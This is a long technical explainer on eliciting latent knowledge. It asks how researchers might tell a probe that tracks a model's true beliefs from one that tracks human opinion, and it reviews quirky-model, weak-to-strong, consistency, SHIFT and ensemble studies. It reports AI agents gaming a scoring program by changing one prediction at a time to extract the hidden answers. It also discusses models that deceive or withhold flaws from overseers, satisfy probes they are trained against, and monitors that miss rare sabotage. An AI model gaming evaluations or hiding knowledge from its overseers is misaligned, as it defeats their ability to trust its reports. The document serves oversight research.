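$$w_t - w_h + w_c + b > 0, \qquad -w_t + w_h + w_c + b < 0$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives $w_t > w_h$. On questions that people can't check, the probe must follow $h$, and the same steps give $w_h > w_t$. No weights satisfy both conditions, so a linear probe can reproduce G only if the model has already combined the three numbers.

But real activations vary in strength, so a linear probe can become G in another way. Suppose $t$ has size 3 on checkable questions but only 0.5 on the others, perhaps because the model is less confident about them, while $h$ always has size 1. Take a statement that the model represents as true and people would call false. The sum $t + h$ is $3 - 1 = 2$ if people can check the statement, and $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ if they can't. The probe's sign therefore matches $t$ in the first case and $h$ in the second, even though the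 probe has no switch. A probe fitted to labels could easily give $h$ some weight, because people are usually right about checkable questions. This is another reason not to fit new probes to the labels.

### Whether truth is simple enough to find

A commenter on Burns's proposal argued that the use of labels matters less than how simply the model represents truth. If truth is a single direction, reading it is much simpler than nearly all the ways of cheating in the ELK report, so any method that favours simple probes should find it, with or without labels. An answer that the model calculates to look true should be more complicated, and stricter consistency checks could rule out most of the remaining alternatives. By this reasoning, T would beat G as well.

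The commenter was less sure about facts that no human understands. A model might use such a fact in its predictions without storing a simple answer to the corresponding question in English. A preference for simplicity will select the wrong probe if decoding the truth from the model's knowledge is more complex than using that knowledge to produce whatever answer minimises the training loss. The commenter thought decoding the truth was more likely than not to be simpler, at least for some time after models surpass people.

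Burns was somewhat more optimistic and expected future models to represent truth much as current ones represent whether a text is positive or negative. Burns's wider aim was to combine enough properties of truth that only one feature could have them all. That could work even if no single property were enough.

They largely agreed that label-free methods are useful for validation. The commenter advised using whatever labels are available, but suspecting overfitting if a method performs well only with them. If a researcher finds a probe without labels and then confirms it with them, that probe is therefore a safer choice than one that needed labels to work.

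Neither of them thought the CCS results settled the matter. The commenter wanted tests on systems such as Go programs, which don't learn from human sentences, because a language model's training text ties its beliefs to what people write. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), most later studies agree that models probably represent truth linearly. But those studies use statements with known answers, so they give little evidence about facts beyond human understanding.

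Two other commenters raised problems that simplicity would not solve. If developers train a model against the chosen probe, the model may learn to satisfy the probe without being right. Burns agreed that the proposal could not withstand such training. A deceptive model might also stop representing the truth once training ends, and compute only what a person would believe. Even a correctly chosen direction would then no longer carry information about the truth.

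### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

The controlled test closest to this question, from 2023 and 2024, is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. They trained a separate copy of each of eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The eight were six Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plus Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

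Bob's errors follow rules. On addition problems, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so the model marks "24 + 35 = 69" as true for Bob and false for Alice. On geography questions, Bob assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital.

The researchers ranked the questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. They trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that tracked the model's next answer would fit the training labels but fail on Bob's questions, much as G fits the checkable questions and fails on the rest.

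Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers averaged 0.53 on his hard questions. One trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions averaged 0.87. They then measured how much of this gap a probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score} - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53}$$

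The best method fitted a probe to the activations for both possible answers to each question. It scored 0.79 and recovered about 75% of the gap. When the researchers changed the name but not the difficulty, it recovered 89%. The probes therefore mostly followed the truth, although their training labels matched the model's next answer just as well as they matched the truth. Recovery also improved with more capable models.

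Results varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on questions about a city's hemisphere and the tone of reviews, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. On capitals and authors, the models had barely learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover.

The choice of layer also mattered, because probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore scored each layer on questions like those in training and chose the earliest one whose margin above chance was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.90 and chance was 0.50, the earliest layer scoring at least 0.88 would qualify. Anyone can apply this rule using easy questions alone. But the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen which layers worked on Bob's questions,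 and they needed the answers to those questions to see that.

Among probes fitted to labels, a good score on Alice's easy questions did not reliably predict the score on Bob's hard ones, which is the most worrying result for someone who has to choose a probe on checkable questions. CCS and a similar label-free method were much more predictable and rarely switched to the model's output, but they recovered only 54% of the gap. Training CCS on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, reduced this to 15%, even though access to unlabelled hard questions is supposed to be the advantage of a label-free method.

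CCS was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, it recovered 67% of the gap when every question in a set followed the same template, and none when the set mixed at least ten templates. The best method fell only from 87% to 83%.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect, without working out the right answer, when the model was answering as Bob. They collected the outputs of probes on all the layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for a new question were from that pattern. The best versions ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's hard ones about 95% of the time. A detector like this could warn researchers that the model is no longer working as it did when they chose the probe. It might also raise false alarms on questions that are unusual only because they are hard.

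These models may be easier to probe than one that has learned G, because the prompt names Bob and the researchers added Bob's errors with a small adjustment to models that already had the relevant knowledge. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared.

Researchers still use quirky models as a benchmark, for example in *MechELK* (2026). Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a model that matches G more closely in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their model reports the software flaws its overseer could probably find and withholds the others.

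### Whether a student copies its supervisor's mistakes

Mallen and colleagues kept the model fixed while fitting their probes, whereas experiments on weak-to-strong generalisation train the model itself. In these experiments, a strong "student" model learns from the labels of a weaker "supervisor" model, which stands in for a human. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the original 2023 experiments, which found that a student at the level of GPT-4 could outperform a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and recover much of the gap between them.

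A student can outperform its supervisor and still copy many of its mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. They trained each student once on the supervisor's labels and once on correct labels. They looked at test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the correctly trained student got right. The student could evidently answer these questions, so a wrong answer after training on the supervisor's labels suggests that those labels misled it.

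Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9% of these questions correctly. If each question had only two possible answers, they gave the supervisor's wrong answer on the other 28.1%. A pure copy of the supervisor would have scored 0%, and a student that used all its own knowledge would have scored 100%. The students were closer to T than to H, but a reporter that repeats more than a quarter of its overseers' mistakes would be hard to rely on.

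Students gained more from this training when their mistakes initially differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for differences in accuracy. This is discouraging for human supervisors, because language models learn from human writing and may share many of our misconceptions.

Theoretical work also suggests that the kind of mistake matters. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of its examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the largest errors. A language model can probably represent any popular misconception because it has read so many statements of it, so filtering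 may help least with H's mistakes.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds that a preference for simple patterns may correct scattered errors but not systematic ones, because systematic errors are often simple patterns themselves. The length of training may matter too. The analysis in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) implies that a student's performance drifts towards its supervisor's unless something constrains the training.

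Students also make mistakes they did not inherit from their supervisors. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measured the share of a student's errors that it made confidently while the supervisor was close to undecided. They call this blind-spot deception, although the measure doesn't require intent to deceive. Of the statistics they compared, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with such errors. A student that makes these errors isn't behaving like G, because it isn't repeating a human opinion, but its answers are still wrong where its supervisor can't help.

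Better training methods can reduce the damage from weak labels, at least in small experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods to judge which of two chatbot responses people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. The agents reached 97% in five days. One of their methods used CCS to decide which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and reached 93%. But when the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

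The agents improved their methods by submitting predictions to a program that held the correct answers and returned a score. Some agents exploited the program by changing one prediction at a time and using the change in score to work out the answers to individual questions. No such program could exist for questions that nobody can answer, so the agents would have had no score to guide their improvements.

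Difficulty is a separate problem from wrong labels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Performance fell significantly as the distance between the levels grew, whether the training questions were easier or harder than the test questions. Success on slightly harder questions is therefore weak evidence about much harder ones. (A February 2026 study of easy-to-hard and label-free methods, which had mixed results, comes up in "Choosing between probes without knowing the true answer".)

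### Hard questions with known answers

In all these experiments, the researchers know the answers to the "hard" questions. Mallen and colleagues explain that they can't use questions that human experts can't answer, because they couldn't score the probes on them. Their hard sums use larger numbers than the easy ones, but all of them can be checked with a calculator.

Such a test can still rule out some versions of G. Let $C_0$ be the questions that supply the training labels, and let $C_1$ be the larger set that the experimenter can answer. Let $G_0$ and $G_1$ be candidates that match T inside $C_0$ and $C_1$ respectively, and give human opinion outside:

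| Where the question lies | $G_0$ | $G_1$ | Answer available to the experimenter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside $C_0$ | Matches T | Matches T | Yes |
| Inside $C_1$ but outside $C_0$ | Human opinion | Matches T | Yes |
| Outside $C_1$ | Human opinion | Human opinion | No |

A probe that does well on the middle row isn't $G_0$, but it could still be $G_1$. As with the series of better and better labellers, a larger set of known answers could rule out $G_1$, but a $G_2$ would still be possible.

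Repeated success at this would still be some evidence for T. If probes kept working on questions well beyond their training labels, one could ask why they would stop exactly where the experimenters' knowledge ends. Similarly, people dismiss "grue" because they know of nothing about 1 January 2030 that would affect the colour of emeralds.

However, the limit of human knowledge affects how a language model is trained. The text it learns from contains correct answers up to that limit and mostly guesses or nothing beyond it. Human raters also stop rewarding correct answers there, because they can't recognise them. Training therefore does less to connect whatever the model knows beyond the limit to statements in plain language, while human opinion remains easy for the model to predict. Experiments with an answer key can't measure how much this matters, because they only include questions that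 humans can answer.

Later events and new proofs come closest to showing whether the choice holds on questions people can't yet check. They could rule out a G that falls back on the expert opinion of the time, but not one that tracks what people will eventually believe.

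## Choosing between probes without knowing the true answer

If nobody can find out whether the diamond is in the vault, a researcher can still ask the people watching the camera whether they believe it is. H tracks what those people believe, so their answer is evidence about which probe is H, even though it isn't a trusted label for whether the diamond is there.

### Asking people what they believe

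Suppose a search has left two probes, A and B, and the researcher knows that one is T and the other is H. For the statement "The diamond is in the vault", A outputs "true" and B outputs "false". The people watching the camera answer "true". If H correctly predicts their answer, A must be H and B must be T, so the researcher has identified T without finding out where the diamond is. Whenever the probes disagree on a true-or-false question, exactly one of them matches the people's answer.

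A probe is more likely to be H if it matches an opinion poll, even though matching a trusted label would make it more likely to be T.

The survey still works when the model is wrong. If training has given a model the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F, the answers of people who reject the claim will match H, as they should. A survey can also identify G, the candidate that follows T on questions people can check and human opinion on the rest. T and G disagree only on the questions people can't check, and G's answers to those match the survey.

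So far this is only reasoning, and it depends on how well H predicts people's answers. Let $s$ be the probability that H matches the survey on a disagreement. Each survey answer then multiplies the odds that the matching probe is H by $s/(1-s)$, as with labels.

At $s = 0.75$, the factor is 3. Leading models picked the most common human response about that often in one earlier test. If seven of ten unrelated answers match A and three match B, the odds that A is H are $3^{7-3}$, or 81 to 1.

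If $s$ is below one half, the survey identifies the wrong probe. In the earlier example, where the model exaggerates people's ignorance, people's answers match T on 150 of the 210 disagreements. Ordinary labels therefore identify T, but a researcher relying on a survey would mistake T for H. In general, a survey of the people who supply the labels identifies the right probe exactly when their labels would identify the wrong one.

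The researcher therefore needs independent evidence that H predicts people well. Statements about matters of taste, such as "Cats make better pets than dogs", might provide it. T has no truth to track there, but H's output should rise and fall with the share of people who agree. If one probe follows the survey percentages closely over hundreds of such statements and the other doesn't, the first is probably H and accurate enough to rely on.

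### More than two candidates

With three candidates, a survey can identify H without identifying T. If two probes both disagree with H on a true-or-false question, they must agree with each other, so the answer can't separate them. The researcher would have to identify every wrong candidate in turn, and many of them have nobody to survey:

| What the candidate tracks | Whom the researcher would have to ask |
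|---|---|
| The typical person's belief | A random sample of the public |
| The best experts' belief | The experts |
| What people will eventually believe | People in the future, after any evidence has come out |
| The best human conclusion | People with unlimited time who make no mistakes |
| A fictional character's opinion | Nobody |
| Whether an answer sounds like a correction | Nobody, since this isn't a belief |

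A probe for the best human conclusion is the most troublesome, because it could be right about nearly everything except the cases that matter most. A researcher could approximate that conclusion by surveying people who have studied a question for an hour, a day and a month. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's ELK competition similarly proposed training a model on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth.

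ARC objected, as it had to better labellers, that the model might learn to simulate a slightly better evaluator who still misses some kinds of tampering. Developers could tag each judgement with the evaluator's place in the series, so that the model has to learn how judgements change as evaluators improve. But the model might then behave badly when given a place that no real evaluator could have occupied. Surveys have the same limit, because they can identify a probe for what people conclude after a month but not for what they would conclude after a thousand years.

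### Recognising a simulator from the inside

Other entrants wanted to recognise a human simulator by its workings. A simulator has to carry out much of the reasoning that a person would, so it should resemble a model that predicts people. ARC describes three ways to look for the resemblance:

- Train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations.
- Measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people well.
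- Compare its structure with that of an accurate predictor of people.

Each of these works only if predicting people's answers differs from answering correctly. ARC suggests using questions people are unsure about, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

ARC's counterexample is the scrambled simulator described earlier. Its extreme form relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that other people can run it but learn essentially nothing from its code. A related 2024 paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studies backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation to prove that no efficient defence works for every program of moderate size. For decision trees, a much simpler kind of model, defending is easier than learning.

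Scrambling threatens the survey less because the survey uses only a probe's answers. A scrambled simulator still matches the people in front of the camera if it answers as they would. But a simulator could imitate people only where they are confident and give arbitrary answers elsewhere, so the survey should cover questions on which people have firm opinions. A direction already present in a frozen model also seems unlikely to be scrambled in this way, since ordinary training doesn't reward hiding it.

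A more practical approach is to learn how a model represents the beliefs of speakers it simulates. Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, in *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, suggested having a model write as North Korean state news and fitting a probe to what that outlet would call true. After repeating this for many simulated speakers, researchers could check whether the resulting probes share a structure that T lacks. The labels are easy to get because they record what a speaker claims, whether or not it is true.

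ARC also considered tests that compare a reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes produce identical video, but a thief has taken the diamond in only one of them. A human simulator gives the same answer for both scenes, while a direct translator gives different answers, so a test could favor the reporter whose answers vary more. However, a simulator could use irrelevant details of the predictor's state as a random number generator to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, which would make its answers vary without tracking the diamond.

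Another entrant imagined a thief who puts a screen in front of the camera faster and faster, until the whole movement fits between two frames. The simulator's answer then changes abruptly, although almost nothing has changed in the vault. Penalising such jumps requires a measure of how much the world has changed, which the predictor's activations may not provide. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, for example, inserting the single word "not" can make them describe a very different world.

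### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns proposed testing the probes on questions that a more knowledgeable model can answer but people can't. H should output about 0.5 on these questions, because people would have no idea, while T should output close to 0 or 1. The researcher keeps the more confident probe, without needing to know whether it is right.

A commenter objected that people are often confident when they shouldn't be, and H will then be confident too. Burns agreed, but pointed out that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

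The test therefore complements the survey, which works best where people hold firm opinions. Whether the diamond is in the vault is a poor question for Burns's test because the observers are sure that it is. A better question might be whether a man or a woman wrote a particular blog post, because people can seldom tell.

The test can't separate T from a probe for what people will eventually believe, because that probe might be confident about the same questions. Separating T from a probe for expert belief also requires questions on which experts have no opinion.

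A different difficulty is that CCS penalises any probe that outputs 0.5, so it may fail to find an accurate H or distort its outputs. Hänni and colleagues suggested replacing the confidence loss with rules about combined statements. For any statements $P$ and $Q$,

$$p(P) = p(P \text{ and } Q) + p(P \text{ and not } Q)$$

A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything breaks this rule, because 0.5 isn't equal to 0.5 + 0.5. The rule still allows a probe to output 0.5 for a coin toss. But a probe could also satisfy the rule by outputting 0.5 for every simple statement and 0.25 for every pair joined by "and". Testing it on statements that aren't independent would reveal the problem, because "Rex is a dog and Rex is an animal" should be as probable as "Rex is a dog".

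Burns thought the idea had a reasonable chance of working but worried that the models of the time were too bad at handling "and" and "or". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* points out that a model has to judge both parts of a compound statement, interpret the connecting word and combine the results.

Confidence alone also doesn't show that a probe is T, because a probe for some irrelevant feature can be confident about everything. Questions that neither people nor the model can answer should reveal this:

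| Question | T | H | Irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fact | Confident | Confident | Confident |
| The model knows, people have no opinion | Confident | Near 0.5 | Confident |
| Neither people nor the model can tell | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Confident |

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested something close to the last row. They mixed proposed solutions to school mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and political claims in between.

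They measured this with a figure they call relative confidence. If $V_m$ and $V_p$ are the variances of the scores for mathematics and politics, and $d$ is the difference between the two average scores, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}V_m}{\tfrac{1}{2}V_m + \tfrac{1}{2}V_p + \tfrac{1}{4}d^2}$$

The result is 80% if the two sets of scores have the same average and the mathematics scores have four times the variance. It is 50% if the two sets have identical distributions. It falls further if a method gives one subject higher scores than the other.

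On Llama 3.1 70B, every method that used no labels for these questions scored below 60%. Some of the same methods ranked a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but they were about as confident about politics as about mathematics. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's own summary, explains part of the failure. Some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Another trained the model on its own labels over several rounds and ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct.

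This counts against Burns's test, because a researcher who kept the most confident probe might keep one that tracks a political leaning. It also weakens the check based on matters of taste, since a probe meant to be T might follow opinion there too. But the experiment didn't compare a known T with a known H, and some of the methods may have failed only because mathematics and politics look so different.

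Burns suggested a separate way to identify a candidate that tracks what a deceptive AI would say. Such an AI could know as much as the model does, so this candidate would be as confident as T. Burns guessed that simulating a deliberate liar requires representing when it lies. If so, the activations behind the deceptive candidate should be better than those behind T at predicting where the two candidates disagree.

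### Consistency under implication

Both T and H give opposite answers for a statement and its negation, but one might follow stricter logical rules more consistently than the other. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of such a rule: a model that calls a material iron shouldn't deny that it is metal. A commenter on Burns's proposal suggested keeping the candidate that follows such rules more consistently. A model that is more intelligent than people should have more consistent beliefs than they do. Removing contradictions from the beliefs of the people it simulates may also not be worth the computation.

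For probabilities, the rule is that if $P$ and "if $P$ then $Q$" are both likely, $Q$ must be fairly likely too:

$$p(Q) \ge p(P) + p(P \rightarrow Q) - 1$$

Suppose that many people believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but few have considered what this implies about motorways, which are wider. With invented outputs, the two probes might look like this:

| Statement | H | T |
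|---|---|---|
| The Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| If the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, so are motorways | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Motorways are visible from the Moon | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Lowest consistent output for the third statement | 0.6 | 0 |

H breaks the rule and T doesn't, so the researcher can choose T without knowing anything about the view from the Moon.

A single consistency test gives only weak evidence. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) introduces consistency tests for language models and scores how informative each rule is, giving negation 1 and implication 0.415. These scores match the number of bits each rule supplies. Two statements can be marked true or false in four ways. Negation rules out two of them, which is one bit, while implication rules out only one, which is $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. A probe that answered at random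 would satisfy an implication three times out of four, so a researcher would need to test many implications.

In 2023, Hänni extended the idea to a search for features that obey every rule of logic or probability, but had not yet run the experiments. The rules are hard to apply to ordinary language because "suppose $P$, then $Q$", "$P$ and $Q$" and "$P$ implies $Q$" can be difficult to tell apart. Hänni therefore proposed using a narrow set of clear statements, such as whether the height of a famous building lies within a certain range. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used the logic of "and" to remove the need for labels in CCS.

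These rules should eliminate most irrelevant features. There is no reason to expect a probe for the letter z, for example, to satisfy "if $P$ then $Q$". But any coherent description of a possible world passes every test, including a description in which no thief entered the vault. An observer who believes that the camera works can consistently believe that the diamond is there, that nobody took it and that the owner still has it. The best conclusion humans could reach would be even more consistent. So this method is best at ruling out probes that track careless popular beliefs, which experts could usually have corrected anyway.

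### Looking at what a classifier computes

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Sam Marks described a cleaner version of the problem. Two classifiers give the same answers on all the labelled data, but one reaches them in an unintended way and will fail on other data. The task is to identify the flawed one without any labelled examples on which the two differ. In the harder version, the researcher has no unlabelled examples of that kind either. T and H fit this description if the labelled data consist of easy facts.

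Because the classifiers give identical answers, Marks proposes examining how each one produces them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method for this called SHIFT, which uses sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, each active on only a few texts. A person can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

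The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender fitted the labels equally well. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, mostly learned gender. The researchers inspected each of the 67 features that contributed most to its answers, judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession, and set those 55 to zero. The accuracies below are for a balanced test set that includes male nurses and female professors, so the answers of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

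| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The final SHIFT classifier did about as well as one trained on labels that separate profession from gender, although SHIFT used no such labels. The sparse features were essential because the researchers could interpret almost none of the model's individual neurons.

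A commenter noted that the texts used to interpret the features came from a large general collection, which presumably included male nurses. Marks expected the biographies in the training set to be enough to interpret them, since some features respond only to female pronouns. The biographies alone couldn't rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when the pronouns refer to a nurse, but that would be a strange feature.

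*SAEBench* (2025) later turned the task into an automatic benchmark that measures how much of the possible improvement removing features achieves. On the original figures, this share is $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 86%. A method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) needs fewer features and much less computing time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used an AI model to identify irrelevant features in probes that did badly on unfamiliar data. But removing these features recovered only a small part of the lost performance, so they weren't the main reason for the failures.

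Marks expects the current form of SHIFT to fail at telling T from H. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. They can easily see that a feature for female pronouns is irrelevant to a person's profession, but a feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be active on almost the same texts. Choosing between these two features would therefore be as hard as choosing between the two probes.

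Marks suggests two approaches. The first is to interpret a feature by its role in the model's computation, which might reveal differences like the separate routers that Steele and colleagues found for belief and reality. The second is to look for settings where the unintended computation is obvious. In the vault example, a classifier that predicts what the camera will show must use information about the camera, while one that tracks the diamond needn't. A researcher might recognise features for cameras even if they can't tell truth from expert opinion.

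### Combining many probes

A researcher who can't choose one probe might combine several and hope their errors cancel. Canavan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using data in which some other feature competes with truth.

In one test, the model had to decide which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense usually changed accuracy by less than two points. Another person's belief therefore interfered more than superficial features of the text did, which is the interference one would fear from H.

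A second test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. In a third test, on online comments, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

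The combined methods started with 128 or 256 probes. Some pointed in random directions, and others followed the main directions in which the activations for paired answers differed. One weighting method relied on agreement. It reversed the answers of any probe that disagreed with the group on most examples, then added that probe to the combination. ARC had rejected a similar proposal in its competition because agreement helps only if some members of the group are already honest, and the simulators may agree with one another more than the honest members do.

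In another method, the researchers gave more weight to probes that did well at comparing the sizes of numbers, an easy task with labels. They also trained single probes using the CCS loss on the hard questions and correct labels on the easy ones.

None of these methods worked reliably. Only the combinations based on the main directions avoided following political leaning on the fact-checked statements, but they failed on the online comments, where only the method that learns from its own labels succeeded. Without labels, a researcher couldn't know which method to trust for a new set of questions.

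Most methods also did poorly when unsafe examples were rare or absent in training. In a test on sequences of computer commands, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, as they might be for an overseer looking for sabotage. Only one method, a probe trained solely on the comparisons of numbers, ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one more than 75% of the time. It did so 87% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 67% on the smaller one. On mathematics, CCS did worse when trained entirely on correct solutions, but not when trained entirely on wrong ones.

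The study left out methods that retrain the whole model, and some of its data are artificial. But the researchers could detect these failures only because they knew the correct answers. If an overseer used the same methods to look for crimes that people wouldn't notice, a failure could go undetected until it did serious damage.

### Acting only when the candidates agree

An overseer may not need to choose a probe at all. The alternative, which a commenter on Burns's proposal suggested, is to reject any action that at least one candidate classes as bad. The commenter also showed how to apply this rule without listing the candidates. For an action $x$, a computer trains a probe to be as consistent as possible while classifying $x$ differently from actions known to be good:

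$$B(x) = \max_p\ \text{consistency}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(x) \ne p(\text{known good actions})$$

If the best such probe is highly consistent, some coherent point of view classes $x$ as bad, and the overseer rejects it.

The cost is false alarms. Suppose that each of $k$ candidates wrongly flags 2% of safe actions, and that their mistakes are independent. The share of safe actions that at least one candidate flags is $1 - 0.98^k$:

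| Candidates | Safe actions rejected out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 396 |
| 10 | 1,829 |
| 100 | 8,674 |

Candidates that track similar groups of people would make many of the same mistakes, so the real numbers could be lower. But the overseer can't reduce them by reviewing the rejected actions, because nobody can label these disagreements. Only the AI could see the merits of many of the rejected actions, such as using a safe new treatment that looks dangerous to doctors, so the overseer would lose much of the benefit of having an AI that knows more than people.

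With a very long list, the rule would reject everything. If a model stores each fact in its own coordinate, a computer can always reverse one sign and get a perfectly consistent probe that flags the action. Counting only prominent candidates, as the commenter suggested, might avoid this, but it is risky because political leaning seemed more prominent than factual accuracy in Canavan and colleagues' data. A strict enough threshold could exclude T, and then the rule would no longer protect against the harms that only T detects.

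The rule is most practical when the list of candidates is short and the overseer has plenty of alternatives. If an AI can offer 20 ways to do a job, rejecting 15 of them because one candidate flags them may do little harm. If it has found only one treatment for a disease, the overseer has to decide whether to trust the candidate that flags it.
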